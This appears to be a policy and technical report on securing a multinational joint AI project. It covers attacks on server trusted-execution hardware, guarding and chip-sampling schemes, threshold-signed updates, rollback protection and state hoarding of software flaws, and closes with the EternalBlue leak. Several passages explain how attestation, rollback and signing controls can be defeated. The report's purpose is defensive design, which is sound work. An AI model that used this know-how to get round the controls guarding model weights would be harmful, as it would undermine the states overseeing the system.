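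*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that works on the newer type of memory in current servers. An attacker who controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install it. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory and made a virtual machine of their own report the measurement of an approved one. TDX's optional stronger mode doesn't prevent the forgery. The researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance and have published the device's design.

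The cost of equipment no longer prevents anyone from attacking the hardware. Before TEE.fail, one research team estimated that a comparable set-up cost about $170,000, easily affordable for a government but not for a dishonest technician.

AMD ties each signing key to a firmware version, but the Milan attack defeats this protection because an attacker with the root secret can calculate the key for every version. The first flaw the attack exploits is in startup code that nobody can change after manufacture, so the members should exclude Milan processors from the project.

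AMD does fix many flaws that attackers can exploit with software alone. In April 2026 it issued patches for Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge reports. Uko, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported that the patches covered three generations of processors. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a new software-only attack with similar results. *SKYFALL*, another recent attack, lets a server's privileged software recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines. A member state therefore can't assume that a fully patched machine will stay safe for long.

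### Why the memory is easy to attack

Battering RAM and DDRop exploit the same gap. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory, but they don't guarantee that the processor always reads back the latest value it wrote (a property called freshness). Old encrypted data still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't distinguish it from current data.

Suppose the approval checker marks an approval as used after the machine runs the job. If the memory then returns its earlier contents, the approval looks unused and the checker accepts it again. This can happen even when the machine is running exactly the code that nine states audited and the measurement is correct.

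A processor can guarantee freshness by building a Merkle tree over its memory, like the tree in a transparency log, and keeping the root inside the chip. But each write changes every hash between the data and the root. With 64-byte blocks, a binary tree needs 23 levels to cover the 8 million or so blocks in 512 megabytes, and 34 levels to cover the roughly 17 billion blocks in one terabyte. Real designs use wider trees with fewer levels, but the extra work still slows the memory.

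Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did protect against replayed data, and it encrypted the same data differently each time. The server versions always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which TEE.fail exploits. Chuang and colleagues write that the change let Intel raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can fix the encryption in its current processors, so a data centre that buys them will have the weakness until it replaces them.

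The members' approval checker and key release would fit easily into 512 megabytes, so a new processor could give the keys the stronger protection at little cost. Protecting the weights would remain a problem, because the decrypted weights of a large AI model would not fit.

### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD's memory encryption is meant to stop someone who removes a memory module and reads it later. The companies don't try to stop active tampering, in which somebody adds a device to a running system, and leave that to the data centre's operator.

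This makes commercial sense. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries mostly about hackers and dishonest administrators. The cloud company could tamper with the servers, but it would probably lose far more in business than it gained. Protecting the servers from the company's own engineers would make every server slower or more expensive, and few customers would pay for that.

The joint project's operator works under the host state's laws, and anyone who defeats the attestation hardware could gain control of the most advanced AI. The states should therefore treat a report from a commercial TEE as good evidence that outside hackers and careless staff haven't tampered with the software, but as weak evidence that the host government hasn't, unless something else keeps that government's engineers away from the machine.

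### Guards and inspectors

The obvious remedy is to guard the machines jointly. An annual inspection would not be enough, since someone can install DDRop's device in minutes and do everything else through software. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and the building's perimeter. Inspectors would check other things, such as seals, at random. Guards would come from different backgrounds and watch each other as well as the host's staff.

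Protection has to begin before the servers arrive. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker could tamper with memory modules at the factory or during shipping. The members could buy more servers than they need, open a random selection on delivery, and then seal the rest while inspectors from several states watch.

Guards can make secret tampering much harder, though they can't stop the host's army from seizing the building. The other members would notice a seizure and stop sending their key shares. The host would also have to switch off an ordinary server to fit a device to its memory, which would erase the key held there. It would gain much more from a device it had secretly installed months earlier.

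Guards wouldn't stop Mior or the Milan attack, because a system administrator can carry out either one without touching the server. The members would therefore have to jointly control the firmware and all the software on the machine, including the software outside the TEE. The host's administrators could no longer log in and make changes alone, even for routine maintenance.

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion and ideally less than $100 million.

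### Tying a report to a place or an owner

A stolen attestation key can be used away from the machine it came from, so a host that extracted one in its own laboratory could produce reports that appeared to come from the guarded site. After TEE.fail, several operators of TEE services began to check where a chip was or to accept only chips on a list, according to Chuang and colleagues.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the TEE's report with one from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM's certificate identifies the machine as part of a particular cloud company's data centre. Their design links the two reports so that an attacker can't combine reports from different machines. They tested it on Google's servers with Intel TDX.

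The method assumes that the data centre's owner is a neutral third party with too much to lose from tampering, but a host state in a joint AI project is not such a party.

*TEE Anchor* does not need a TPM. The organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the attestation report. In Sakurai's tests on Intel's processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The organisation can also cancel a certificate without waiting for the chip maker, which is useful when somebody discovers a break-in.

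The other members can't let the host vouch for its own machines, so the nine states could jointly act as the organisation that vouches for them. A processor's certificate would need signatures from six members, who would sign only after their inspectors had seen the chip in place. A smaller group, perhaps three members, could suspend the certificate.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance already does something similar. Its members jointly keep a signed, append-only registry that links chips to physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and can involve on-site witnesses and radio tags that show tampering. Sakurai considers this too costly for a single company that only wants to identify its own servers, but nine governments sharing one data centre could afford it more easily.

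The states would still need guards, because a registry can't stop someone from tampering with a listed chip.

### Security chips with open designs

The members could reduce their dependence on the manufacturer's keys by using a root of trust with a public design. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped start, has produced an open design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, an open design developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block of circuits that a company can build into a larger processor. Every state could examine these designs line by line, as it would the source code of the approval checker.

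A separate chip could also generate its own signing key after delivery, while inspectors watched. The states would record the public key and accept it in place of the manufacturer's certificate. If the chip worked as designed, no company would know the private key.

OpenTitan and Caliptra help establish which firmware a machine started. They don't encrypt the server's main memory, so they wouldn't have stopped Battering RAM or DDRop from interfering with the processor beside them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, notes that open-source hardware projects usually have limited resources. Governments could easily provide more, since the cost would be small compared with that of an AI data centre.

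A public design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, because nobody can hash a finished chip the way nine states can hash a binary.

### Inspecting chips at random

Aarne and Petrie propose putting representatives of each major bloc inside the chip factory. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor. A random sample, perhaps one in 1,000, would go through much more demanding tests, and inspectors would photograph some of those chips in enough detail to compare them with the design.

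If inspectors choose each chip with probability p, and an attacker has altered n chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a sampling rate of one in 1,000 and a batch of 1,000 altered chips, the result is 63%. It depends heavily on the size of the batch:

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
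| 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Inspecting a random sample of chips works well against a state that wants to secretly train a large model on thousands of altered chips. It works badly against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Even if ten chips were altered, inspectors would have to examine about 26% of all the chips to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the ten, and detailed imaging usually destroys the chip.

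The inspectors also have to recognise an altered chip. If they miss half the altered chips they examine, the 63% falls to 39%. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers built a back door into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The circuits and layout stayed the same, so inspectors would almost certainly miss it even with an electron microscope. Sampling can't find a back door in the official design either, because every chip in the sample would match that design.

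Aarne and Petrie also suggest distributing finished chips at random, so that an attacker who had altered 100 chips out of 100,000 couldn't be sure of getting any of them. The joint project's members could choose the data centre's chips by lot and keep the rest as spares or send them to national laboratories.

### Can rivals build a chip that both sides trust?

Aarne and Petrie think states can trust the attestation hardware. Their device, a small processor beside each AI chip, would sit inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. They expect it to reach a very high degree of assurance, given enough time. If the states couldn't agree on one processor, each of two blocs would build its own to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs ever differed.

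A back door in one processor would then achieve nothing unless the other had the same one. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed that the blocs weren't working together. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say the second processor might raise security costs from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, which they don't think would ruin the plan.

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists worked on shared electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. New AI hardware takes years to develop, and Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months.

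In Cankaya's system, each side trusts only its own simple computers. A fibre splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass fused together, copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A small device records hashes of the traffic, and the other side later asks for a random sample of the original data. Both sides' computers examine the sample in a sealed room at the data centre and repeat the AI calculations. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

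The splitters and other optical parts are the only equipment that both sides must trust. They contain no software or logic, so an inspector can check them fairly easily or take one to a laboratory at short notice. The AI chips that repeat the calculations don't have to be trustworthy. A simple computer gives them the inputs but not the answer that the data centre's owner claimed, so they can't copy it.

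| | Aarne and Petrie | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The shared device, or at least its enclosure and the part that compares two processors | Optical parts without any logic |
| Main physical protection | Oversight of factories, and devices that disable themselves when someone opens them | Continuous monitoring of the data centre |
| Time | A basic version fairly soon, a highly secure one later | Weeks or months |
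| Cost | Perhaps 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price | Below 10% of the monitored hardware's price, ideally below 1% |

Both proposals let rival states check each other's processors, but they differ over where the comparison takes place. Aarne and Petrie put it inside a sealed enclosure that both blocs have to trust. They suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, but admit that the science of physical defences is less established than cryptography. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build an enclosure that can resist a capable government without guards, and so puts the comparison in a guarded room. Cankaya's approach needs fewer new inventions if the states can keep inspectors there permanently. If the host won't allow that, the states need an enclosure that can resist tampering without guards.

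Either side can also disrupt a system that requires both sides' processors to agree. If one bloc's processor deliberately gives a wrong answer, Aarne and Petrie's device locks. In Cankaya's system, the result stays in the room, but a deliberate fault can itself leak one bit of information. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum number of faults in advance and investigating any excess.

The most important difference between Cankaya's system and one for a joint AI project is their purpose. Cankaya's is meant to detect afterwards whether a country broke the rules on its own computers with its own models, and that country can read its data the whole time. A joint project has to keep the host from reading the weights at all, and a later audit can't recover a copy that has already been made. Taps on the network cables could still help by revealing an unapproved job or a large file leaving the building.

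Checking that two processors produce the same outputs doesn't fully protect a secret key, because one of them could still leak it through a radio signal or small changes in timing. The project could reduce this risk by giving each processor only part of the key, so that neither could leak all of it.

The members could use both approaches. They could protect the first data centre with guards, inspected cables and commercial TEEs, which all exist now. Meanwhile, they could develop a jointly trusted processor just for counting approvals and releasing keys. It would be far simpler than an AI chip and wouldn't need to be fast, so it would have a better chance of succeeding than most of the devices that Cankaya rejects.

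The weights would still have to go to the GPUs, where the model runs. Aarne and Petrie propose surrounding each GPU with a tamper-resistant enclosure, and Cankaya proposes monitoring the room and every cable that leaves it. Neither proposal would let the members verify that the GPU itself has no back door.

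## Approving updates: signatures, expiry dates and protection against old versions

Even well-audited software needs changes, because programmers find bugs, new chips need new firmware, and the members may want to amend their rules. Each change goes through the updater, so anyone who can make it accept a bad update can change the multi-key policy.

Suppose an update is meant to speed up logging but also changes the approval checker's threshold from six to one. Once the machine installs it, the host can approve the next job alone. An update could also give the host this power without changing the threshold, by adding five more of the host's own keys to the list of members' keys.

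The members may therefore want to require more signatures for a change to the voting rule than for an ordinary repair. In *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a number in a settings file, within a fixed range, might take a smaller majority.

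If changing the signature threshold takes nine signatures but changing the rest of the code takes six, six members can install a checker that ignores the threshold. The stricter requirement therefore has to cover every part that could be used to bypass it, including the checker, the key release, the updater and the firmware. Only harmless settings, such as how often the log is backed up, can safely have a lower threshold. The updater also has to classify each change itself, because a dishonest proposer would choose whichever label required fewer signatures.

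### An ordinary update

With nine members and a threshold of six, a routine update could go as follows:

1. **Propose.** A member or contractor submits the new source code, a list of the changes and the reasons for them.
2. **Audit.** The national teams review every changed line and check whether the change affects anything they had approved earlier.
3. **Rebuild.** The nine states and the official builder compile the program and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, the members follow their dispute procedure.
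4. **Sign.** Each state that approves signs a release statement, which gives the binary's hash, its version number and its expiry date.
5. **Log.** The statement goes into the transparency log, and the waiting period begins.
6. **Install.** The updater checks the signatures, the version number, the date and the proof from the log. It then installs the binary and restarts the machine.
7. **Change the reference values.** Each state's key service stops accepting the measurement of the old version.

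The states have to calculate the new reference value before step 6, or the updated machine will fail attestation and receive no key shares. For a few days the key services can accept both versions, so that the machines can switch one at a time. Step 7 is easy to forget because the updated machines work without it. But until at least four of the nine key services drop the old value, the host can reinstall the old version and still collect six shares.

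With a two-week wait after step 5, even a trivial change takes most of a month, so urgent repairs need a faster procedure.

### Counting the signatures

Petrie and Aarne give the signature check as a short program. In plain steps, their version works like this:

1. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware.
2. Start an empty list of valid signers.
3. Take the first signature. If the signer isn't on the list of authorised parties, skip it.
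4. If the signer has already counted once, skip it.
5. Check the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the list.
6. If the list now has *k* names, accept the update. Otherwise, take the next signature and go back to step 3.
7. If the signatures run out first, reject the update.

Step 4 stops one member from signing six times. The list of authorised parties and the number *k* are inputs to the program, so the machine has to protect both as carefully as it protects the program.

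The program doesn't check the version number or the date, so a version that six members signed three years ago still passes, even if they have since found a serious flaw in it. The updater needs separate checks to reject old versions.

### Separate keys and expiry dates

The Update Framework is a free specification for secure software updates. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signature threshold.

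| Role | What it signs | Possible key holders in the nine-member project |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs | The nine members, with keys kept offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | The nine members, with a second set of offline keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | The nine members, with a third set of offline keys |
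| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | Automatic servers in several member states |

The snapshot stops an attacker from combining files that were never meant to be used together. For example, a new approval checker might record used approvals in a different place from the old one. If the host ran it with an old key release program that still checked the old place, an approval could work twice, even though six members had signed both files.

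Every signed file has an expiry date. The timestamp expires soonest, so a machine can quickly detect if someone is withholding new versions. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that a server usually renews the timestamp automatically, with a key that is at high risk because it stays online. A thief who stole only this key couldn't approve a malicious file, but could present an old snapshot as the latest one until that snapshot expired. In the joint project, the witnesses' dated signatures on the log could replace the timestamp.

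Changing the root list is the most delicate operation because the list determines whose signatures count. A new list must meet the signature thresholds of both the old list and the new one. Suppose a tenth member joins and the threshold rises from six of nine to seven of ten. The change needs signatures from at least six of the nine keys on the old list and at least seven of the ten on the new list, so six existing members and the newcomer are enough. Signing under the new rule also shows that enough keys on the new list work, which prevents a typing error from locking everyone out.

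Each root list must have a version number exactly one higher than the last, so a machine switched off for a year has to go through every list it missed, in order. For other files, the number must not go down. That rule allows what the specification calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who briefly controls the keys publishes a file with a very high version number, and the machine then rejects every genuine update as too old. To recover, the members would replace the stolen timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes the machine delete the version records it kept for those two roles.

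The Update Framework has two limits. First, if a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, safe recovery is nearly impossible, according to the specification. The members would have to install a new list of keys on the machines in person. Second, if the signed files expire, the updater stops the update and reports a possible attack, but the software already on the machine keeps running. A host could therefore keep an old version by ignoring the report.

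### Unanimous approval or six of nine

*Part III* of the same report (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses how states could control updates to the rules on AI chips. In its basic arrangement, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each update. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into every device.

Requiring unanimity lets any approver veto a change, which makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also slows every decision and lets the state most willing to take risks block a new restriction that the others think a danger justifies. Adding approvers makes this worse, because the most risk-tolerant member of a larger group is likely to accept more risk. To keep the number of approvers down, smaller states could share one seat.

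The alternative is a vote in which *k* of *n* signatures are enough to approve an update, so *n* − *k* + 1 states can block it. If six of nine signatures are required, four states can block an update, because only five signatures remain. Aarne and Petrie give the number needed for a veto as *n* − *k*, but in this example three refusals would still leave the required six signatures.

A state that can't block updates alone has to worry that the others will approve one that harms it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. However, some states might welcome a majority's power to restrain a single country if they weren't sure which country it would be.

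If the members of MacAskill's project treated software updates as major decisions, the United States could block any update on its own with its 52% of the votes. To block one, the other founders would need four refusals or more than a third of the votes. The updater would have to check the weighted votes as well as the number of signatures, because if it required only six signatures, six other founders could approve an update without the United States.

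### Expiry dates that stop the machine

A new rule has little effect if states can avoid it by not installing the update. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each version expire after a set period, such as three months. The device tracks the time with its own clock and locks if nobody installs a newer version before then. The first versions might last only a month so that the states could fix early bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

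Expiry dates create a new danger, because every device locks if the states can't agree on the next version. A state could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. This threat would be most serious from a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal would disable only its rivals' chips.

Aarne and Petrie consider two ways to reduce this danger. One is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version without changing it. The other is to fall back on a permanent set of stricter rules when a version expires. Small computations would always remain possible, a guarantee they compare to a bill of rights.

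The table shows how many of nine states could block an update, or halt the machines by refusing to sign anything.

| Arrangement | States that can block an update | States that can halt the machines |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must sign, no expiry | 1 | None |
| All nine must sign, versions expire | 1 | 1 |
| All nine must sign, versions expire, five can extend | 1 | 5 |
| Six must sign, no expiry | 4 | None |
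| Six must sign, versions expire | 4 | 4 |
| Six must sign, versions expire, five can extend | 4 | 5 |
| Six must sign, versions expire into a fallback | 4 | None, but 4 can force the machines into the fallback |

The last column matters less in a joint project than it does for Aarne and Petrie, who are writing about chips that each country owns and uses alone. Locking one of those chips takes away something its owner could otherwise do. In the nine-member project, each job already needs six approvals, so four states can stop all new work by withholding approval, without touching the updater. An expiry date gives them little extra power. It could still cause trouble by accident, for instance if an election delayed a government's signature, so the members should start work on each new version well before the old one expires.

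A fallback suits ordinary chips better than it suits the software that guards the keys. It has to be permanent, and Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could repair a flaw in it without the users' cooperation. The unchangeable startup code in AMD's Milan processors shows how damaging a permanent flaw can be. Petrie and Aarne also find it difficult to choose the right level, since a generous fallback weakens the rules and a very strict one is almost the same as having no fallback.

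If the fallback could release the weights, four states could trigger it by refusing to sign, and it might then keep working for years under rules that nobody could tighten. The joint project's fallback should therefore be able only to report what software it is running and to accept a new version with six signatures. An expired machine could never recover if it couldn't accept a new version.

Some members may want a promise that no later update will reduce their rights. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that limit future rules, but doubt that anyone could define a ban on unfair rules precisely enough for a machine to enforce. A numerical limit is easier to define. For example, the members could build the updater so that no update can lower the threshold below six. But this works only if the part that enforces the limit can never be updated, which would also make any bug in it permanent.

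### When states sign two versions

If an extension needs fewer signatures than an update, a few members can sign a stricter version and then secretly extend the old one for their own use. Machines that receive only the extension cannot detect that the new version exists.

If an update needs six signatures and an extension needs *x*, the two groups of signers must share at least 6 + *x* − 9 members. That makes three for two conflicting updates, but only two if five signatures are enough for an extension. The members can choose *x*, but they face a trade-off:

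| Signatures needed for an extension | States that must sign both documents | States that can halt the machines by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |

In the first row, nobody has to sign both documents. The three states that voted against the stricter version could extend the old one by themselves, and the members' vote would have no effect on machines those states controlled.

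The first remedy Aarne and Petrie propose is to require more signatures for an extension, but they object that this lets a smaller group coerce the others by withholding signatures. In the nine-member project, four states can already stop every new job, so requiring six signatures for an extension leaves the others little worse off.

Their second remedy combines attestation with a block on returning to an earlier version. Owners could evade this by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and then using them in a secret data centre. This is also less useful in a joint project, because a missing chip receives no key shares and so can't decrypt the weights unless somebody has already stolen the key.

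The third remedy would make double signing technically impossible. Each state would keep its private key inside a protected processor, which would put a serial number or a time on everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The processor would have to create the key itself, because a state that loaded the key from outside could keep a copy. The other members would also have to trust a device in that state's custody, just as they have to trust machines in the host's building.

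The transparency log is a simpler defence. If the updater accepts an extension only with proof that it is in the log, all nine monitors will see it. A machine that must obtain a recent view of the log will also find the newer version there and can reject the extension. States could still sign both documents, but their signatures would be permanent evidence against them. Proving that a state has *not* signed something is harder, and Petrie and Aarne note that it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the state's key.

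### Protection against old versions

If version 7 has a flaw and the members replace it with version 8, the six signatures on version 7 remain valid. A host that wants to exploit the flaw can then reinstall version 7 without forging anything.

Rollback protection prevents a chip from running old software versions. The chip stores the lowest version number it may run, and software can raise this number but never lower it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, calls this mechanism a ratchet and relies on it in a design for AI chips that stop working without a regulator's licence. Nvidia's product documentation lists rollback protection for its H100 chip.

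The stored minimum version number has to rise after each update. Petrie warns that a flawed version stays usable indefinitely if its number isn't below that minimum. But raising the minimum too early is risky, because if it is already 8 and version 8 fails to start, the machine has no version left that it may run. A cautious operator checks that the new version works before raising the minimum, and until then the host can still go back to an older version.

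An attestation report therefore has to include the minimum version as well as the current one. A machine that reports version 8 today could run version 7 tomorrow if its minimum is still 7. Petrie suggests adding the minimum to the report if a chip doesn't already include it.

Chips can store the number in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but not restore. Space is limited, and Petrie guesses that an AI chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each new version burned one fuse, a hundred fuses would last 25 years at four releases a year, but less than two years at one release a week.

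Other designs keep the number in ordinary memory outside the processor and use a special counter to detect old copies. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026) is the first practical security study of such counters in PCs. With physical access and cheap equipment, the researchers restored an earlier state on current AMD and Intel laptops, which erased the record of wrong guesses at a PIN. They informed the companies concerned, but none had committed to fixing the root causes. They tested PCs, not AI servers, so the members would have to examine the counters in their own machines. If those had similar weaknesses, a host could erase the approval checker's record that it had already used an approval.

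As a second defence, each state's key service can keep its own record of the lowest acceptable version and of every approval already used. The host can restore old memory in its own building, but it can't reset records held in Ottawa or Tokyo. To run version 7, it would have to get five other services to release their shares to a machine that reported version 7, or forge a report that the machine was running version 8. Attacks on attestation hardware have made such forgeries possible on some processors, so the chip's own ratchet is still useful.

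Chips that don't depend on other states' keys need another arrangement. Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that the chip must renew from time to time and that states the oldest software version allowed. The chip stops if its licence expires or its software is older than that. Operators can deliver the licence by any route, including a one-way link that lets data in but not out, so the chip needs no internet connection.

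A chip with a three-month licence can keep running an old version for up to three months, while very short licences create constant work. Petrie adds that an owner could save up licences for later use. A regulator can prevent this by issuing a new licence only after it receives an attestation report showing that the last one has been used. In the joint project, each set of key shares works like a licence for one job, so a state that wants to enforce a new version has to wait, at most, until the current job ends.

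### Installing a stricter version late

Aarne and Petrie describe an awkward side effect of rollback protection. Suppose several states agree to a stricter version for the chips they own. Most install it at once and can't go back, but one state delays, perhaps blaming a technical fault. Until that state installs the new version, it alone can do what the version forbids.

Every state can foresee this, so each has a reason to install last. Limited lifetimes only reduce the problem. If the old version has ten weeks left when the new one appears, a state can wait that long without breaking any rule.

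In a joint project with data centres in several countries, the hosts would face the same temptation. Suppose a new version limits how much computing power a training run may use. The host of the largest site could install it last and finish a bigger run in the meantime. The members could prevent this by setting a date after which all the key services stop sending shares to machines with the old version, wherever those machines are. Machines without the new version would then sit idle, so a host would gain no advantage by delaying past that date.

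The date wouldn't stop a job that was already running, because the machine would have the key in its memory. The members could refuse to approve long jobs in the weeks before a stricter version takes effect, or end every job on the same day. They should also give the host no more advance notice than they give everyone else.

### Rebuild before you vote

On the Internet Computer, a network of servers in independent data centres, people are already asked to check the hash of a rebuilt copy of the software before they approve an upgrade. Holders of the network's digital currency can lock up their coins to vote on changes. DFINITY, the foundation that develops most of the software, proposes a new version of the main operating system about once a week.

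According to Internet Computer's *Verifying proposals*, each proposal contains the hash of the new system image and instructions for rebuilding it. A script downloads the official image, builds another from the source code and prints both hashes, which should match the one in the proposal. If the voters approve, the upgrade process checks the hash again before installing the image.

In most votes, a reviewer reports a successful build and matching hashes, checks the changes and votes to adopt, as one did in August 2025 (Tim (2025), in *Proposal to elect new release rc--2025-08-14_03-27*). But in DFINITY's *Proposal to elect new release rc--2025-07-11_03-31* (2025), a reviewer named Gautier ran the check twice on the main image, found that the hash didn't match and voted to reject it. The image for the underlying host system did match, so Gautier reviewed its changes and was ready to approve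 it. Gautier was right not to approve a file that he couldn't reproduce, although a mismatch on one person's computer isn't evidence of tampering.

Few voters do this work. Most holders either vote by hand or set their account to copy somebody else's vote. According to the Internet Computer's documentation, once trusted voters have voted, a majority of the others follow automatically. CodeGov, the review group where Gautier was a trial member, has almost no voting power of its own, but its followers bring it 5–6% of the total on the topics it covers. CodeGov's *Voting Neuron Grant Application* sets a target of finishing each review within 48 hours and before DFINITY votes, so that followers have an independent opinion to copy.

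DFINITY's *Voting Neuron Grants* pay people to check proposals. In 2025, DFINITY offered two grants for each of seven kinds of proposal. Reviewing new versions of the operating system takes about 15 hours a week and pays $7,500 a month, or twice that for a team that assigns at least three reviewers to every proposal. Two grants can therefore pay for as few as two reviewers. If both go to teams, as they did in the first round, they pay for at least six. Grant holders must submit evidence for at least 90% of the proposals on their topic, and each of a team's three reviewers must show that they did the checks individually (DFINITY's *What are Voting Neuron Grants*).

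Funding seems to affect whether reviewers stay. Krzysztof Żelazko, a reviewer in Poland, wrote in the discussion of the 2025 grants that several teammates had left over the previous year, mostly because of a lack of funding and repeated delays in choosing grant holders. He had continued alone in his spare time. The cost would be trivial for governments. Two team grants for the operating system come to $30,000 a month, or $360,000 a year, although a state that wanted to audit the enforcement software thoroughly would have to spend more.

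Copying votes would be a greater danger for the nine members, because their threshold is meant to count separate judgements. A small state with few experts might routinely sign whatever a trusted ally had signed. If four members copied the United States in this way, a single rebuild in Washington would produce five signatures, and the updater would need only one more.

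## When a member state finds a flaw and keeps it secret

An update with six valid signatures can still contain a flaw that every audit missed. All nine members have the full source code, so any of them might find the flaw later. The members can repair it if the finder reports it. But a member that keeps the flaw secret, which security specialists call hoarding, may be able to secretly get around rules that still bind the other eight.

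### Who gains by staying silent

The temptation depends on who can use the flaw.

| Flaw | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|
| A crashed job writes part of the key into an error report | The host, whose staff read the error reports |
| A specially made job file copies model weights into the job's results | Any member that gets a job approved |
| A key service releases its share without checking the approvals | The host, if at least five other states use the same program |

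Only the host gains from the error-report flaw, so the other eight members have good reason to report it, although one might offer it to the host in return for a favour. The job-file flaw is harder to deal with because every member could use it, and each might hope to be the only one that knows about it.

According to a researcher quoted in Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, governments hoard flaws because disclosing one that rivals don't know about lets those rivals protect themselves against it while keeping their own secret flaws in reserve. Each of the nine members could reason this way about the other eight, so they might all hoard even though they would all be safer if everyone reported.

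A secret flaw also makes the power to block updates more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state able to get around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the next version and let its rivals' chips lock when the current version expires.

In the nine-member project, that state would need three allies to block the update, and it would benefit only if it had machines of its own. Letting a majority extend the old version would remove the threat, but the flawed version would stay in use because the other states wouldn't know it needed repair.

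### What governments do with flaws now

In the United States, agencies that find a flaw use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to tell the software's developer or keep the flaw for spying and police work (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). One of the main considerations is how likely somebody else is to find it. The rules, which the White House published in November 2017, exempt some flaws that the government has promised a foreign partner it will keep secret, so one member of a joint project could keep another's discovery secret.

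According to an NSA figure in slides that Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented in 2017, more than 91% of flaws were disclosed. That percentage doesn't show how dangerous the remaining flaws are. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023 but didn't say how many it kept secret.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, require companies that make network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. They also forbid people to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had told the American developers of Log4j, a widely used program, about a severe flaw, and the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. A member state with a similar law could learn about flaws from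 its own companies while stopping them from warning the other members.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a remedy is available. The report goes to a national response team and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. The national team forwards it to other countries where the product is sold, but may delay this in exceptional circumstances.

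The EU's duty applies to manufacturers and, as TechTarget points out, covers only flaws that attackers have already used, so it doesn't require a government to reveal an unused flaw that its intelligence service has found. The American process leaves that decision to the government, and under the Chinese rules the government learns of flaws. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), discussed on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, calls for a coordinated international effort, but the nine members would have to write a duty to reveal such flaws into their own treaty.

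### How EternalBlue escaped

The NSA found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network and built a tool called EternalBlue that exploited it to take over computers remotely. According to press reports, the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. That month, FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) reported that the leaks had raised questions about American stockpiles of undisclosed flaws. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

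On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another malicious program, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion.

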